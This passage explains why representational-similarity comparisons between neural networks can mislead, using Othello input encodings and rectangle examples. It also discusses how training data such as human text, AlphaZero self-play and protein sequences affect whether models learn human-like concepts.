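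The choice of inputs also matters in Othello. Suppose one network represents black discs as 1, white discs as −1 and empty squares as 0, while another uses 1 for "mine" (the player to move) and −1 for "yours". When white is to move, every disc has the opposite sign in the second network. The dot product of two such positions is the same in both networks, because the sign changes cancel. Comparing these dot products only for positions with white to move would therefore show perfect agreement. Including positions with black to move would reveal the difference.

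Low similarity can be just as misleading, because two equivalent descriptions can give different nearest neighbours. A 6-by-2 rectangle is closer to a 6-by-3 rectangle than to a 4-by-3 one when measured by width and height, but closer to the 4-by-3 rectangle when measured by area and proportion, since both have an area of 12.

Freiesleben says that part of a network represents a concept only if that part is active when the concept applies and intervening on it affects what the network can do with the concept. Comparing similarities does not test whether any particular part meets either condition.

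### What the training data contain

Training on human text favors human concepts, because text is full of distinctions that people have found worth naming. A model has to track many of these distinctions to predict the next word, whether or not they would be the best variables for another task. The results for Word2Vec and CLIP fit this explanation.

AlphaZero learned from its own games, and protein models learn from sequences shaped by evolution, so their training does not favour human categories in the same way. They may still learn human categories that help with their task, as AlphaZero did with many chess concepts. But Huh and colleagues expect convergence mainly in systems that perform many tasks, and acknowledge that specialised systems may do better with shortcuts or representations "detached from reality".

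The comparisons with people mostly cover everyday objects and words, for which human categories are well established and training data are plentiful, so the agreement rates may not apply to chess positions or genomes. Comparing CLIP with VGG-16 does not isolate the effect of language, because the two models differ in more than their exposure to text. A better test would be to train networks of the same design on the same images, with and without captions, and compare their odd-one-out choices with people's.
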